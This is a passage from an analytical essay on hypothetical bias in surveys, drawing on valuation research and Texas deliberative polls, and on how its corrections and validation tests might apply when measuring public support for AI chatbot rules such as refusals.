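Only about 8% of the people the utilities tried to reach attended the meetings. Luskin and colleagues compared these participants with people who answered the telephone survey but stayed at home. The two groups differed significantly on 7% of the questions about willingness to pay, which is close to what chance would produce, but on 81% of the questions about joining optional programs. The participants could therefore represent other customers fairly well on what the utility should do for everyone,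 but poorly on what people would sign up for.

Even a perfectly marketed tariff would have the same weakness as a test based on donations, because someone who declines to give alone may still vote for a charge on everyone. If a wind farm costs a million customers 50 cents a month each, a customer who values it at $3 a month should vote for the charge, because she gains $2.50. But if the utility asks her to donate 50 cents, her money pays for one-millionth of the wind farm, which is worth far less than a cent to her.

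Texans made the same argument in the group discussions, pointing out that a small increase in everyone's bill would buy much more renewable power than donations from volunteers. Before the meetings, 25% to 36% of people, depending on income, wanted to charge only the customers who chose to pay. Afterward, 22% to 28% did.

Participation in green tariffs can also change over time. Greentech Media's *US Voluntary Clean Power Sales Keep Surging* reports that one in four customers of Portland General Electric, in Oregon, had joined its program by 2019. A low sign-up rate in the first few years may partly reflect how well a company markets its program.

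### What the utilities and the state did

The utilities mostly followed the preference for sharing the cost. They began to include renewable power in their plans and charge all customers for it, and several also piloted voluntary tariffs. In 1999, the Texas legislature required companies selling electricity for profit to get about 3% of it from renewable sources by 2009. By 2003, the state had more than 1,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity.

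The 1999 paper *What Texans want from their electric utility* credits the first wave of projects mainly to the utilities' discovery that customers preferred renewables. Lehr and colleagues are rightly more cautious, because Texas has excellent wind, turbines were improving, and bids for some new projects were already competitive with fossil fuel plants. The polls still probably influenced the people who ran them, because utility managers and state regulators attended the meetings and heard customers discuss the costs. Their presence also gave participants an unusually good reason to believe their answers would count.

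The law was not a referendum, so it can't show how Texans would have voted on the charge. The best evidence comes from Central Power and Light, which planned, more than a year after its poll, to add 25 to 50 cents to every monthly bill to pay for a new wind farm. The company told the poll's participants about the project and its higher cost, and asked whether the amount was too much, too little or about right. They found the plan acceptable and suggested that the company might do more. When opponents challenged the charge, the company cited the participants' answers.

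The follow-up was much closer to a binding question than the original poll. The company described a real project with a stated price that every customer would have to pay, and participants were no longer in a discussion group they might have wanted to impress. The result shows that their support lasted beyond the weekend. But 50 cents was well below what most of them had said they would pay, so the follow-up can't confirm that they would pay the larger sums. It also provides no information about the views of customers who had missed the meeting.

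### Time to think, with money at stake

None of these polls and assemblies can say whether deliberation reduces hypothetical bias, because none of them compared what deliberators said with what they did when the same choice was real. An experiment would need four groups: people who deliberate and people who don't, with half of each making hypothetical choices and half making real ones. The effect of deliberation would be:

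change in bias = (stated value − real value, after deliberation) − (stated value − real value, without deliberation)

Suppose people who haven't deliberated say they would pay $3 a month for wind power but actually pay $1.50, while people who have deliberated say $4 and pay $3. Deliberation has raised the stated amount but reduced the bias from $1.50 to $1. If the people who deliberated paid only $1.50, the bias would have grown to $2.50. The Texas utilities could observe only the rise in the stated amount, which is consistent with either result.

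Such an experiment should also separate the effect of discussion from that of time to think. In a deliberative poll, weeks can pass between the invitation and the meeting, and people may read, watch the news and talk to their families. openDemocracy describes a design that adds a questionnaire just before the meeting. Changes between the first and second questionnaires show what people learned or reconsidered before they met, and any further change in the third shows what the meeting added. The Texas utilities used only two questionnaires. If most of the benefit came from the waiting, an AI developer could get it by sending people a short briefing and asking for their answers a week later, for a small fraction of the price of a forum.

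### How far this applies to AI agents

The record from Texas gives some support to the kind of conclusion participants reached at Stanford's 2025 forum, where they were more open to riskier uses of AI agents if the agent had to ask for approval first. Texans similarly moved from wanting renewable power above all to wanting a mixture of sources. Both groups ended up with a qualified view that took account of competing aims, and a developer could reasonably trust such a view more than a simple poll on whether agents are safe.

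A developer should put less trust in forum results that depend on amounts. The forum can show that people want approvals for payments, but not whether they would accept two interruptions a week or forty. Deliberation worked in Texas partly because the experts knew roughly what a wind farm cost. Nobody yet has an equally solid figure to give participants for how many mistakes an approval step prevents, especially as agents change from month to month.

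The burden of approval requests from AI agents also falls less evenly than the cost of the wind farm. The wind farm added about the same small sum to every household's bill, so participants could estimate its cost about equally well. Someone who lets an agent run a small business may face hundreds of requests, while another participant faces two.

The lost referendums are only a partial guide to how the public would receive AI rules, because developers don't put their rules to voters who have never heard of the issue. Users learn about a rule by using the product, and after a month of approval requests they will know things that neither the forum participants nor Ontario's voters had a chance to learn. The losses are still a warning to any company that expects the public to accept a rule because an informed sample did. The ballot in British Columbia named the assembly, but a user who gets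 a refusal has no way of knowing that 500 people spent a weekend discussing the rule behind it.

A company could easily copy Central Power and Light's follow-up. Before introducing an approval step, it could tell the forum's participants how many times a week the agent would interrupt someone who uses it as they do, and ask whether that is too many, too few or about right.

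## Whether corrections from valuation research carry over to AI rules

Most corrections that economists use against hypothetical bias add only a few sentences to a questionnaire, while a deliberative poll takes a day or a weekend. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviews 56 tests of such corrections. About half compared the corrected answers with more realistic choices, such as ones involving real money. The rest only compared corrected answers with uncorrected ones and counted lower answers as a success, which makes sense only if the uncorrected answers were too high. Nobody knows whether surveys overstate or understate support for a given AI rule, so a correction that lowers measured support has not necessarily improved the estimate.

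### What respondents read before they answer

The most common correction is cheap talk, a script that warns people about hypothetical bias just before they answer. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments*, collected the scripts from 172 articles. In a typical one, researchers tell shoppers that people say they would pay more in surveys than they do in stores, because it is "easy to be generous when you do not really have to pay", and ask them to answer as if they were in a real store. This should help people who have forgotten about their budgets.

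Most of these scripts also tell people which way to change their answers. One told respondents that 80% of people in an earlier study had said they would buy a product and only 43% had bought it. A similar script for the refusal rule would have to warn people against overstating their support for refusals. If some respondents were exaggerating their opposition, the warning would make their answers less accurate. An Italian food survey used safer wording that didn't mention a direction. It told people that survey answers sometimes differ from real choices, for example because people want "to make a good impression".

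A consequence statement tells respondents how someone will use their answers, which should give them a reason to be truthful. For an AI rule, it should cover both their influence on the decision and the restrictions they will have to accept. Haghani and colleagues describe a renewable energy survey in which people were willing to pay more if they believed their answers would affect policy, but less if they believed they would really have to pay. A developer that promised only to consider the answers might therefore increase support for a rule without making respondents think about which of their requests the AI would refuse. It would do better to say that it will adopt the rule if most respondents vote for it, and that the rule will then apply to their own accounts. The promise has to be true, so a company that wants to remain free to reject the result can't use this wording.

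Some researchers ask participants to take an oath instead. In the version quoted in Loomis's *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys* (2014), participants sign a statement that they will "tell the truth and always provide honest answers". The idea comes from psychological research on commitment, which suggests that people try to act consistently with a promise. Early laboratory results were good, but three of the four choice experiments that Haghani and colleagues found showed no change in willingness to pay. Those experiments had no real choices for comparison, so there may have been no bias to remove. In *The Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth* (2010), Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues used an oath in Sweden and China, and some of its effects differed between the two countries. Such differences are a problem for AI pilots that combine answers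 from many countries.

Honesty priming is a subtler technique in which people unscramble sentences containing words related to honesty before answering. It removed the bias in one food experiment but had no effect in a survey about water pollution. Neither priming nor an oath would have helped the woman who approved the refusal rule before her father's double dose, because she answered honestly but failed to imagine the situation she would be in.

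Basing survey questions on respondents' own experience might reduce hypothetical bias. Haghani and colleagues describe a study of commuters that built its hypothetical options around trips the commuters had taken. Its estimates of what people would pay to save time matched those from real choices, while a conventional survey's estimates were too low. With permission, an AI developer could show respondents questions they had asked a chatbot and the answers they would have received under a proposed rule. But most people's histories would probably not include rare cases such as a medical emergency, so the survey would need to add a few.

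Changing the available answers can also help. Loomis explains that people may agree to pay too much because they worry that saying no would suggest they don't care about the cause. Some surveys therefore let people support a program without accepting the stated price. A survey about the refusal rule could offer the answer "protect teenagers, but not by refusing everyone". In the one formal test Loomis cites, a version with six payment options produced stated values slightly below real ones, so extra options may overcorrect.

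Giving people more time has had mixed results. In health surveys, a night to think reduced what people said they would pay by up to about 40%. But in a study of hygiene programs in Africa, people with extra time asked for smaller payments to take part than people who answered immediately. Real participation showed that both groups had asked for too little, so the extra time had increased the error. A developer that gives people a week to think about an AI rule therefore shouldn't assume that the later answers are more accurate.

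### Counting only confident supporters

Researchers can also correct answers after collecting them. They usually do this by asking everyone who says yes how certain they are, often on a scale from 1 to 10, and counting the less certain yeses as no. They reason that people who are unsure about paying are the most likely to back out.

Suppose 1,000 people answer a question about the refusal rule and 800 agree with it. Of those 800, 560 are at least 8 out of 10 certain. Then:

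corrected support = supporters who are certain enough ÷ everyone who answered = 560 ÷ 1,000 = 56%

The result depends on where the developer sets the cut-off. The table shows one way the same 800 supporters might be distributed.

| Minimum certainty | Supporters who still count | Corrected support |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 800 | 80% |
| 6 | 710 | 71% |
| 7 | 640 | 64% |
| 8 | 560 | 56% |
| 9 | 430 | 43% |
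| 10 | 270 | 27% |

The rule has majority support with a cut-off of 8 but not with a cut-off of 9. Valuation researchers choose between such cut-offs by making the same offer to another group for real money. If 43% of that group pay, 9 is the right cut-off for that survey. Loomis reports that counting answers below 7 as "no" has matched real donations reasonably well. He warns that donations may understate what a cause is worth to people, which would make the cut-off too strict.

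No AI survey has a matching group whose votes on the rule took effect, so a developer can't find the right cut-off this way. The developer could use the cut-off of 7 from the donation studies, but only by assuming that hesitant supporters of a chatbot rule are as likely to change their minds as hesitant donors. Loomis passes on the advice to report results for several cut-offs when the right one is unknown. In this example, doing so would show that the majority depends on people who are fairly sure but not certain.

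The corrected result also depends on how the question is worded. Suppose the developer had instead asked whether the chatbot should answer questions about dangerous doses, and the same people had answered consistently. The 200 opponents of the refusal rule would then say yes. If 120 of them were at least 8 out of 10 certain, corrected support for answering would be 12%, leaving 88% for refusal. The same opinions would give the refusal rule 56% or 88% support, depending on which side had to be certain. Excluding uncertain people on both sides would give it 560 out of 680, or 82%.

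Counting unsure respondents as supporters of the status quo may suit a vote on a new tax. But a chatbot has to respond in some way to every question about medicines, so the developer would need to decide whether refusing or answering is the status quo. The developer could avoid that choice by asking respondents on both sides how certain they are and publishing the full results.

Certainty is also a poor test for morally appealing rules. Someone can be certain that chatbots should protect children and still object when the rule affects him. Haghani and colleagues cite a warning that certainty scores are easy to influence and can be related to irrelevant information. In one flood protection survey they describe, accounting for uncertainty increased willingness to pay.

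### Leaving out people who think they will be ignored

Another correction is to ask respondents whether they think the survey will have any effect, then drop those who say no, as the researchers in Middleborough did, or give their answers less weight.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 respondents think an AI company will take the survey into account, and 60% of them support a rule. Among the 300 who doubt it, support is 30%. The rule has 51% support if everyone counts equally, about 55% if each doubter counts as half a person, and 60% if the company drops the doubters. Middleborough's researchers could check which figure was closest because the town voted. An AI company has no such vote to check against, and it has an interest in finding that people who distrust it shouldn't count. It should publish the results for both groups and keep both in the total.

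### Paying people for truthful answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, pays people according to how their answers compare with everyone else's. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The researchers reward accurate predictions, and they also reward answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The second part of the score is:

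score for an answer = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ average share people predicted)

Suppose 30% of people oppose the refusal rule, but the average prediction was 20%. An opponent scores ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.41, and a supporter scores ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8), or about −0.13.

This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A woman who opposes the rule will probably expect more opposition than its supporters do. She should therefore expect others to underestimate how common her answer is, which makes it the answer most likely to earn a bonus. She doesn't need to understand the math, since researchers usually tell people that truthful answers will maximize their scores.

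Choice-matching, which Xhakollari and colleagues also list, has a similar aim. It bases part of a respondent's payment on how well other people who gave the same answer did on a second task, such as predicting the results. She does best by giving her real opinion, because she expects people who share it to make predictions like her own.

Such payments could help with two known limitations of surveys listed in *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a paper on surveys in AI research and governance. Respondents may satisfice, which means saving effort by giving any answer that will do, or they may give answers that other people will approve of. But the payments reward respondents for reporting what they think now, even if they would think differently after living with the rule.

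Lee (2023), in *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the serum alone, cheap talk alone and the two together. In one experiment, Lee asked people whether they would give children with cancer $5 they had just earned, and in another, how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a week.

| Group | Chose to donate $5 | Median payment to give up Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Real choices | 29.7% | $15.61 |
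| Hypothetical choices | 61.3% | $4.94 |
| Hypothetical, with cheap talk | 47.9% | $10.64 |
| Hypothetical, with truth serum | 45.3% | $5.03 |
| Hypothetical, with both | 29.5% | $11.58 |

In the donation experiment, using both methods removed the whole gap, while cheap talk alone removed about 42% of it. The Facebook result may be more relevant to AI rules, because people were giving up a service they used. They asked for less than a third as much money in the hypothetical version as in the real one, and the truth serum alone hardly changed this. If people similarly underestimate how much they would miss a chatbot's help, surveys will overstate their willingness to accept refusals.

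Lee suspected that the real Facebook figure was too high because those participants had to deactivate their accounts and let the researchers check. He gave another group both corrections and asked them to imagine the same procedure, and their median was $15.00, close to the real figure. Real choices can therefore be a misleading standard for judging hypothetical answers if the hypothetical question leaves out an unpleasant part of the real procedure.

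### Asking what other people would choose

People may answer more realistically about others than about themselves because they don't need to make themselves look good. Two laboratory experiments that Loomis cites removed the bias by asking people what others would pay. Haghani and colleagues describe a study in which Menapace and Raffaelli compared answers with real grocery purchases. There, this method reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. It could also overcorrect, since people may be too cynical about others.

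Paying people for accurate predictions may not correct hypothetical bias if the predictions are scored against survey answers. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) reports surveys in the United States and Britain about AI in social welfare. Participants took the perspective of either a benefit claimant or a non-claimant. Some of those in Britain also predicted the other group's answers and earned three pence for each prediction within 5 points of that group's average answer. The payment gave them a reason to take the other group seriously, but if claimants had misjudged how they would react to the AI, someone who predicted their answers perfectly would have repeated the mistake.

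That study's title refers to people's tendency to assume that others think as they do. This is a particular risk for chatbot rules, because someone who has never needed urgent medical information may not realize how badly others need it. A developer using this method should ask people who have been in that situation as well as people who haven't.

### How much of the gap the corrections remove

The most encouraging figures come from Penn and Hu's 2018 meta-analysis. As Crane reports, cheap talk reduced the difference between hypothetical and real spending by 41%, consequence statements by 95% and certainty questions by 99%. If people said they would pay $20 but paid $10, cheap talk would reduce the stated amount to $15.90, a consequence statement to $10.50 and a certainty question to $10.10.

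These estimates come from a statistical comparison of many studies, which may differ in other ways too. For example, researchers who include a consequence statement may also write clearer questions. An average of 99% can also result from large errors in both directions that cancel out. Of the ten estimates Loomis lists for certainty questions, six show the bias eliminated, two show it reduced and two show it overcorrected. Of his eight estimates for cheap talk scripts, three show the bias eliminated, three show it reduced, one shows it overcorrected and one shows no effect.

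Champ, Moore and Bishop (2009), in *A comparison of approaches to mitigate hypothetical bias*, tested both methods against actual payments. Both produced average values consistent with what people paid. The certainty question also produced a pattern of answers similar to actual payments at every amount the researchers asked about, which is stronger evidence than a matching average.

Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, combined 67 studies and found that the cheap talk script lowered stated values by about 20%. This agrees well with the earlier estimate, because taking 20% off a stated $20 gives $16. The same cut would turn a stated $12 into $9.60, which is too low if people actually pay $10. However, the cut might be smaller for the $12 answer, because Penn and Hu found that the script works better when the actual bias is larger. They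 also found larger effects for public goods and when the script was combined with a budget reminder or another correction.

The 2025 review gives less reason for optimism. Xhakollari and colleagues found 12 articles that tested cheap talk and published the script. Three reported that it worked, four had mixed results and five reported that it didn't. The three favorable articles compared people who had read a script with people who hadn't. None of the three included real purchases, so they show that the script lowered stated values, but not that it made them more accurate. One of the five unfavorable articles did include real purchases, but it found no hypothetical bias for the script to correct.

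Longer or more complete scripts were not clearly better. Effective scripts used the word "pay" more consistently, but 12 articles are too few to show that the word was the reason they worked. If it was, the finding will be of little use for AI rules that have no price.

### When people already believe the survey counts

All these corrections assume that respondents are answering hypothetically. But many people think surveys influence decisions, and Anthropic's participants had good reason to think so. In *Are we doing more harm than good?*, a University of Tennessee working paper, Chopra and Vossler (2024) asked what happens when researchers correct answers that didn't need correcting. Their experiments tested cheap talk, an oath and certainty questions with both hypothetical choices and incentive-compatible choices involving real payments.

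| Correction | Hypothetical choices | Real choices |
|---|---|---|
| Oath | Lowered willingness to pay | Raised it by over 30% |
| Certainty questions | Lowered it substantially | Lowered it substantially |
| Cheap talk | Not given in the summary of results | Same average, but a stark difference between the sexes |

The most surprising result is that if people would truthfully pay $10 on average, an oath would raise the figure to more than $13. Perhaps promising to be honest makes people feel they should stand by the causes they say they support. Whatever the reason, the same oath could lower one respondent's answer and raise another's if only one of them believed the survey counted.

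The cheap talk result shows why an unchanged average can be misleading. A script that moved men's and women's answers in opposite directions could leave total support for an AI rule the same while creating a disagreement between them. That would matter in a system like Anthropic's, which chose statements by how much support they had in each opinion group.

Certainty questions lowered values even when people were spending real money, so some people who were unsure about their choice must still have been willing to pay. This casts doubt on the 99% figure. A method that always lowers support will perform well in studies where support starts too high, but it will make accurate results too low. If the 800 votes for the refusal rule had been cast in a binding vote, a cut-off of 8 would have thrown out 240 real votes.

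Chopra and Vossler suggest using screening questions so that researchers apply corrections only to people prone to the bias. An AI developer could ask respondents how likely the company is to act on the results, and show a warning only to those who think it won't. This is better than correcting everyone, but it relies on what people say they believe, and the warning could still push a respondent in the wrong direction.

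### What a real benchmark would add

Lee's survey comes closer than any other AI survey to using these corrections fully. After his experiments with donations and social media, he used cheap talk and the truth serum together to value 12 AI services, such as fraud alerts from credit card companies. He estimated their combined value to Americans at about $189.1 billion a year. He had no data on people's real choices about those services to check this against, so the estimate assumes that the method works for AI as it did for donations and social media. He also measured what AI services are worth to people, which is a different question from how AI should behave.

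Researchers can give people real choices about chatbots, at least for private use. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, participants talked to four AI assistants and said how much they would pay for a week's subscription to each. The researchers told participants that one assistant would be picked at random, and that anyone who bid at least the cost of providing it would get access at that cost, while everyone else would pay nothing.

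Since a bid doesn't affect the price, people do best to bid what the assistant is worth to them. Suppose a week of access is worth £4 to someone. If she bids £2 and the price is £3, she misses access she would have been willing to buy at that price. If she bids £6 and the price is £5, she pays £1 more than the access is worth to her.

A developer could use the same procedure with two assistants that differ only in how readily they refuse medical questions. One group would make a real choice between them. A second group would make the choice hypothetically and say how certain they were, and the developer would look for the certainty cut-off that made the two groups' answers match. That cut-off would be based on choices about AI rather than on donations to conservation.

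Even that cut-off would not suit a hard rule, because subscriptions are private choices. People also might not need any medical information during the week they paid for. Calibrating answers about a hard rule would require a group of people who knew, before they voted, that their vote would decide the rule for all of them.

### Which corrections developers could use

Developers can already use corrections that give survey respondents information or show how firm their answers are, but corrections that replace the answers with a new figure need a benchmark.

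| Method | Judgment for AI rules | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence statement | Usable now | It gives people a reason to answer carefully, if it is true and covers the drawbacks |
| Extra answer options and examples from people's own chats | Usable now | They make the choice clearer without favoring a side |
| Standard cheap talk | Not transferable | It assumes that people overstate; a neutral warning is safer but needs testing |
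| Honesty oath | Usable with a benchmark | It can raise or lower answers, depending on what people believe |
| Certainty question | Usable now to report several cut-offs; one corrected figure needs a benchmark | The cut-off can decide whether a rule has a majority |
| Dropping doubters | Usable with a benchmark | It may remove a company's critics |
| Truth serum and choice-matching | Usable with a benchmark | Honest people can still misjudge how a rule will affect them |
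| Asking what others would choose | Usable with a benchmark | Predictions need a real outcome to check them against |
| Dividing by a standard factor | Not transferable | The factors come from money, and support for a rule has no price |

Even within valuation research, a correction factor may not carry over from one good to another. Loomis describes a method that compares hypothetical and real bids in a laboratory and applies the ratio to a larger survey. Its inventors warned that a ratio measured on goods that can be delivered in a laboratory might not apply to some public goods. An AI developer would be extending the ratio much further, from purchases to rules about what a chatbot tells strangers.

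Combining corrections is also risky. Lee's combination worked better than either method alone, but Loomis cautions that using too many corrections can push estimates below the true value. A developer that warned people about overstating, counted unsure supporters as opponents and then reduced the total by a standard factor could turn a real majority into an apparent minority. It would have no binding vote to reveal the mistake.

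## Whether the bias changes which rules are chosen, and how to test it

A survey can exaggerate support for a rule without changing whether the developer adopts it. If 90% of respondents approve of a rule and 75% would support it in a binding vote, a developer with a threshold of 75% or lower adopts it either way. The bias matters when it lifts a rule above the threshold or ranks it ahead of another rule that people would prefer in practice. Anthropic ranked statements and OpenAI ranked replies, so for pilots like theirs, errors in the ranking matter more than errors in the overall level of support.

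### The average bias and the difference between two rules

A survey's average bias doesn't show whether it got the order right. Fitzgerald distinguishes the average gap between hypothetical and real answers from what he calls interactive hypothetical bias, which is how much the difference between two options changes with the stakes. For two AI rules, A and B:

interaction = (survey support for A − survey support for B) − (real support for A − real support for B)

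The bias in the gap between A's support and B's equals the bias in A's support minus the bias in B's. If equal numbers of people judge each rule, the average bias is half the sum of the two biases, which isn't enough to calculate the difference between them. In the table below, rule A has 80% support in the survey and rule B has 75%.

| Real support for A | Real support for B | Average bias | Interaction | Real winner |
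|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 10 points | 0 points | A |
| 70% | 75% | 5 points | 10 points | B |
| 74% | 81% | 0 points | 12 points | B |

The survey with the largest average bias picks the right rule, and the one with no average bias picks the wrong one.

Fitzgerald found a similar mismatch when he reanalyzed an experiment in which 348 people divided five euros with a stranger. Some found the money in their own envelope and could give it away, while others found it in the stranger's and could take it. People passed on about 9.3 percentage points more of the money when it was imaginary. But the effect of using the "give" version instead of the "take" version was about 9.5 points lower with imaginary money than with real money. If the two versions had equal numbers of participants, imaginary money raised transfers by about 14 points in the "take" version and 4.5 points in the "give"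 version. The estimate of the 9.5-point difference is imprecise, with a 95% range from about −20 points to just above zero.

In another experiment he reanalyzed, people were 18 percentage points more likely to say they would buy a yogurt than to actually buy it. Some participants also saw the yogurt in a virtual supermarket, and the effect of seeing it there differed by only about 5 points between hypothetical and real choices, which could easily be chance. So even a large average bias may barely change a comparison between two conditions.

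Most experiments on hypothetical bias vary only the stakes, so they can't estimate an interaction. Comparing separate studies doesn't solve the problem, because economists usually pay participants according to their choices, psychologists often don't, and the two fields recruit different people. The ratios from the meta-analyses are therefore a poor guide to whether a survey ranks two AI rules correctly.

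### What a loss of support would do to Anthropic's list

In Anthropic's pilot, about 85% of each opinion group agreed with a statement at the 0.723 cut-off. If one in ten of those people would not agree under real stakes, agreement would fall to 76.5% in each group, and the consensus score, which multiplies the two shares, would fall to about 0.59.

If every statement lost the same fraction of its supporters, Anthropic's list would not change. Every score would shrink by 19%, but the order would stay the same, and Huang and colleagues selected statements by rank. If they had used a fixed pass mark of 0.723 instead, only statements that originally scored about 0.89 or more would still have passed.

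The list could easily change if some statements lost more support than others. A statement that scored 0.75 would drop below the 0.723 cut-off if it lost 2% of its supporters in each group, and a statement just under the cut-off that lost none could replace it.

The loss could also occur in only one group. Suppose the smaller group has a fifth of the participants and loses one in ten of its supporters, while the larger group loses none. A statement at the cut-off would fall to 0.65, even though fewer than 2% of all participants had changed their minds. Multiplying the shares therefore makes the result sensitive to bias in a small group's answers. Fitzgerald warns that hypothetical stakes can affect two groups differently, so a small average bias across all participants would not rule out a larger bias in one of them.

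### Which rules might lose the most support

Nobody has measured how support for different AI rules changes once people live with them, so any ranking of which rules would lose support is conjecture. Rules that require refusals seem most likely to lose it, at least among people who have needed an urgent answer. In Anthropic's pilot, a good candidate for losing support is the principle that a chatbot should give no information unless it is very confident.

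Some evidence suggests that people dislike refusals when they see them. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people judge chatbot replies after reading an innocent or harmful reason for asking the question. Participants preferred full answers whatever the reason. They reacted badly to flat refusals, and giving general information without usable details instead reduced negative reactions by more than half. But participants were imagining someone else's reasons and didn't need the answers. They might also dislike a refusal and still vote for the rule that requires it.

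Warnings could lose support more widely, since people might see them many times a day. People might also learn to skip them, and then support would hold up but the warnings would do little good. Limits on what a chatbot remembers could be unpopular because users notice each time they have to repeat themselves, but not the privacy breaches that the limits prevent. Rules about honesty or fairness probably inconvenience people less often. If so, refusals, warnings and privacy limits would rank too high in surveys compared with honesty and fairness.

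Experience could also make a rule more popular. In the four-week trials by Kirk, Hale, Summerfield and colleagues, people at first found an AI that sought a relationship with them 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than one that avoided it. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had warmed to the more distant AI. A survey held after one conversation would have overstated people's preference for the friendlier version. An early survey could likewise understate support for a restrictive rule that annoys people for a few days before they get used to it.

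### A survey that got the order right

Few researchers have checked whether surveys rank options as people do in real decisions. The best check against real votes comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to hold referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and voted by secret ballot. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared these votes with a 2014 survey of 1,979 citizens in the same municipalities. Respondents judged imaginary applicants whose sex, age, origin, education, language skills, years in Switzerland and integration varied at random.

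In the real votes, origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The most accurate version of the survey showed two applicants side by side in a table and let respondents accept or reject each. Its estimates of each characteristic's effect differed from the effects in the real votes by 2 percentage points on average and 9 at most.

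The same survey was much worse at predicting how many applicants voters would reject. Its responses implied a rejection rate of 21%, but voters had rejected 37% of the real applicants. A developer could accept this kind of error if it only needed to know which of two rules people prefer.

The result depended heavily on the survey's design. When respondents read a short paragraph about one applicant at a time, much as voters had, the survey missed the effect of origin almost entirely. In that version, 72% of respondents accepted every applicant, compared with 56% when they saw pairs in a table. People who accept everyone raise the approval rate, and their answers don't show which traits matter to voters. Participants in Anthropic's pilot also judged one item at a time, so a developer might learn more by showing two rules side by side.

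The choice of respondents mattered too. Hainmueller and colleagues repeated one of the paired designs with students and staff at a university in Zurich and found no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. One estimate from this group was 28 points off the real votes. An AI developer that surveys only enthusiastic users could misjudge the public in a similar way.

### Surveys that got the order wrong

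Later comparisons have been less encouraging. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 invented applications to German employers offering apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to judge similar applicants in a survey, and 480 completed it. A Turkish name reduced the chance of a real interview by 7 points but made no difference in the survey. When the applications were real, applicants who had dropped out of college did 2.8 points better than those who had never gone, though this difference could be chance. In the survey, they did 5 points worse.

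The overall invitation rates were close, at 54% for real applications and 59% in the survey. They aren't strictly comparable, because the survey included some applicants with weaker qualifications. Even so, the pattern is the reverse of the Swiss one, since the survey roughly matched the overall rate but didn't reproduce the differences between applicants.

Pickett (2025) disputes Forster and Neugebauer's claim that the two parts of the study were nearly identical, because they used different names, photographs and applicant details. Forster and Neugebauer (2025) reply in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* that matching these details exactly would not have solved the problem, since the real applicants were competing against a different pool of people. A developer testing its own rules could avoid much of this dispute by using the same wording in the survey, the ballot and the product.

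Political corruption is a starker example. A meta-analysis, *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (2020), found that voters punished corrupt candidates by about 32 points in survey experiments and by zero in field experiments. Part of the difference may be because real voters never noticed the information. Still, a party that relied on the surveys would expect an honest candidate to beat a more popular corrupt one, when the honest candidate could lose.

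Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, reviewed 16 such comparisons. Where acting demanded little of people or social norms were weak, surveys often identified what influenced decisions but overstated how many people would act. Where norms were strong and acting demanded a lot, as with discrimination in hiring, surveys got both the influences and the numbers wrong. The Swiss votes involved strong norms, but a secret ballot demands almost nothing of a voter, which may be why the survey did well.

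By this reasoning, surveys should be fairly reliable for choosing between two rules about the length or layout of answers. They should be least reliable for comparing a morally appealing rule that inconveniences people, such as refusing some requests in order to protect teenagers, with a more neutral one. An unequal bias would also do the most harm in this comparison.

### A direct test with a binding vote

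A developer could find out whether hypothetical bias changes its choice of rules by letting people try the rules and then vote on them. Suppose it is considering two: the chatbot refuses questions about dangerous doses, and the chatbot keeps nothing from earlier conversations. The test would have these steps:

1. Participants read both rules and say whether they support each, as in an ordinary survey.
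2. They use the chatbot for two weeks under one rule and two weeks under the other, in random order.
3. The developer randomly tells half of them that their final vote is advisory. It tells the other half that any rule with a majority will apply to their accounts for the next three months.
4. Everyone votes yes or no on each rule, and the developer carries out the result of the binding vote.

The difference between the advisory and binding votes would show how real consequences affect people who already know the rules. The difference between the first answers and the advisory vote would show the effect of trying the rules, although other events during the month could also change people's minds. Adding a group that answers twice without trying the rules would help separate these effects. For the developer's decision, the most useful result is how much the answers change in total between the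 first answers and the binding vote, and whether they change more for one rule than for the other.

Rare situations are hard to test. If only 5% of participants met a refusal in two weeks, and every supporter among them turned against the rule, support would fall only from 80% to 76%. The developer could ask participants to bring some health questions to the chatbot each week, or it could recruit extra people who care for sick relatives and report that group's votes separately.

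### How many people the test would need

Researchers usually plan a study to have 80% power at the 5% significance level. This means that it would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five, and would report a difference only one time in 20 if there were none. For yes-or-no votes, the approximate sample size is:

people per group = 7.85 × sum of p(1 − p) across the groups ÷ (difference to detect)²

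Here p is the share voting yes in a group, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. To detect a fall in yes votes from 80% in an advisory vote to 75% in a binding one, the developer would need 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.05², or about 1,090 people per group.

Testing whether the bias differs between two rules takes more people than testing for it on one rule, because the estimate combines sampling errors from four vote shares instead of two. Suppose making the vote binding lowers support for the privacy rule from 80% to 77% and support for the refusal rule from 80% to 72%. If each person votes on only one rule, the developer would need about 2,200 people in each of four groups to detect the 5-point difference between these drops.

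If everyone votes on both rules, the survey needs fewer people, because each person provides two votes. This also removes some noise, since a person who likes restrictions in general will tend to support both rules, and that tendency cancels out when the developer compares them. The reduction in the number of people needed depends on how strongly the two votes are correlated.

| What the developer wants to detect | Design | People per group | Total |
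|---|---|---|---|
| A fall from 80% to 75% for one rule | Two groups | 1,090 | 2,180 |
| A 5-point difference between the falls for two rules | Four groups, one vote each | 2,200 | 8,800 |
| The same, with uncorrelated votes | Two groups, two votes each | 2,200 | 4,400 |
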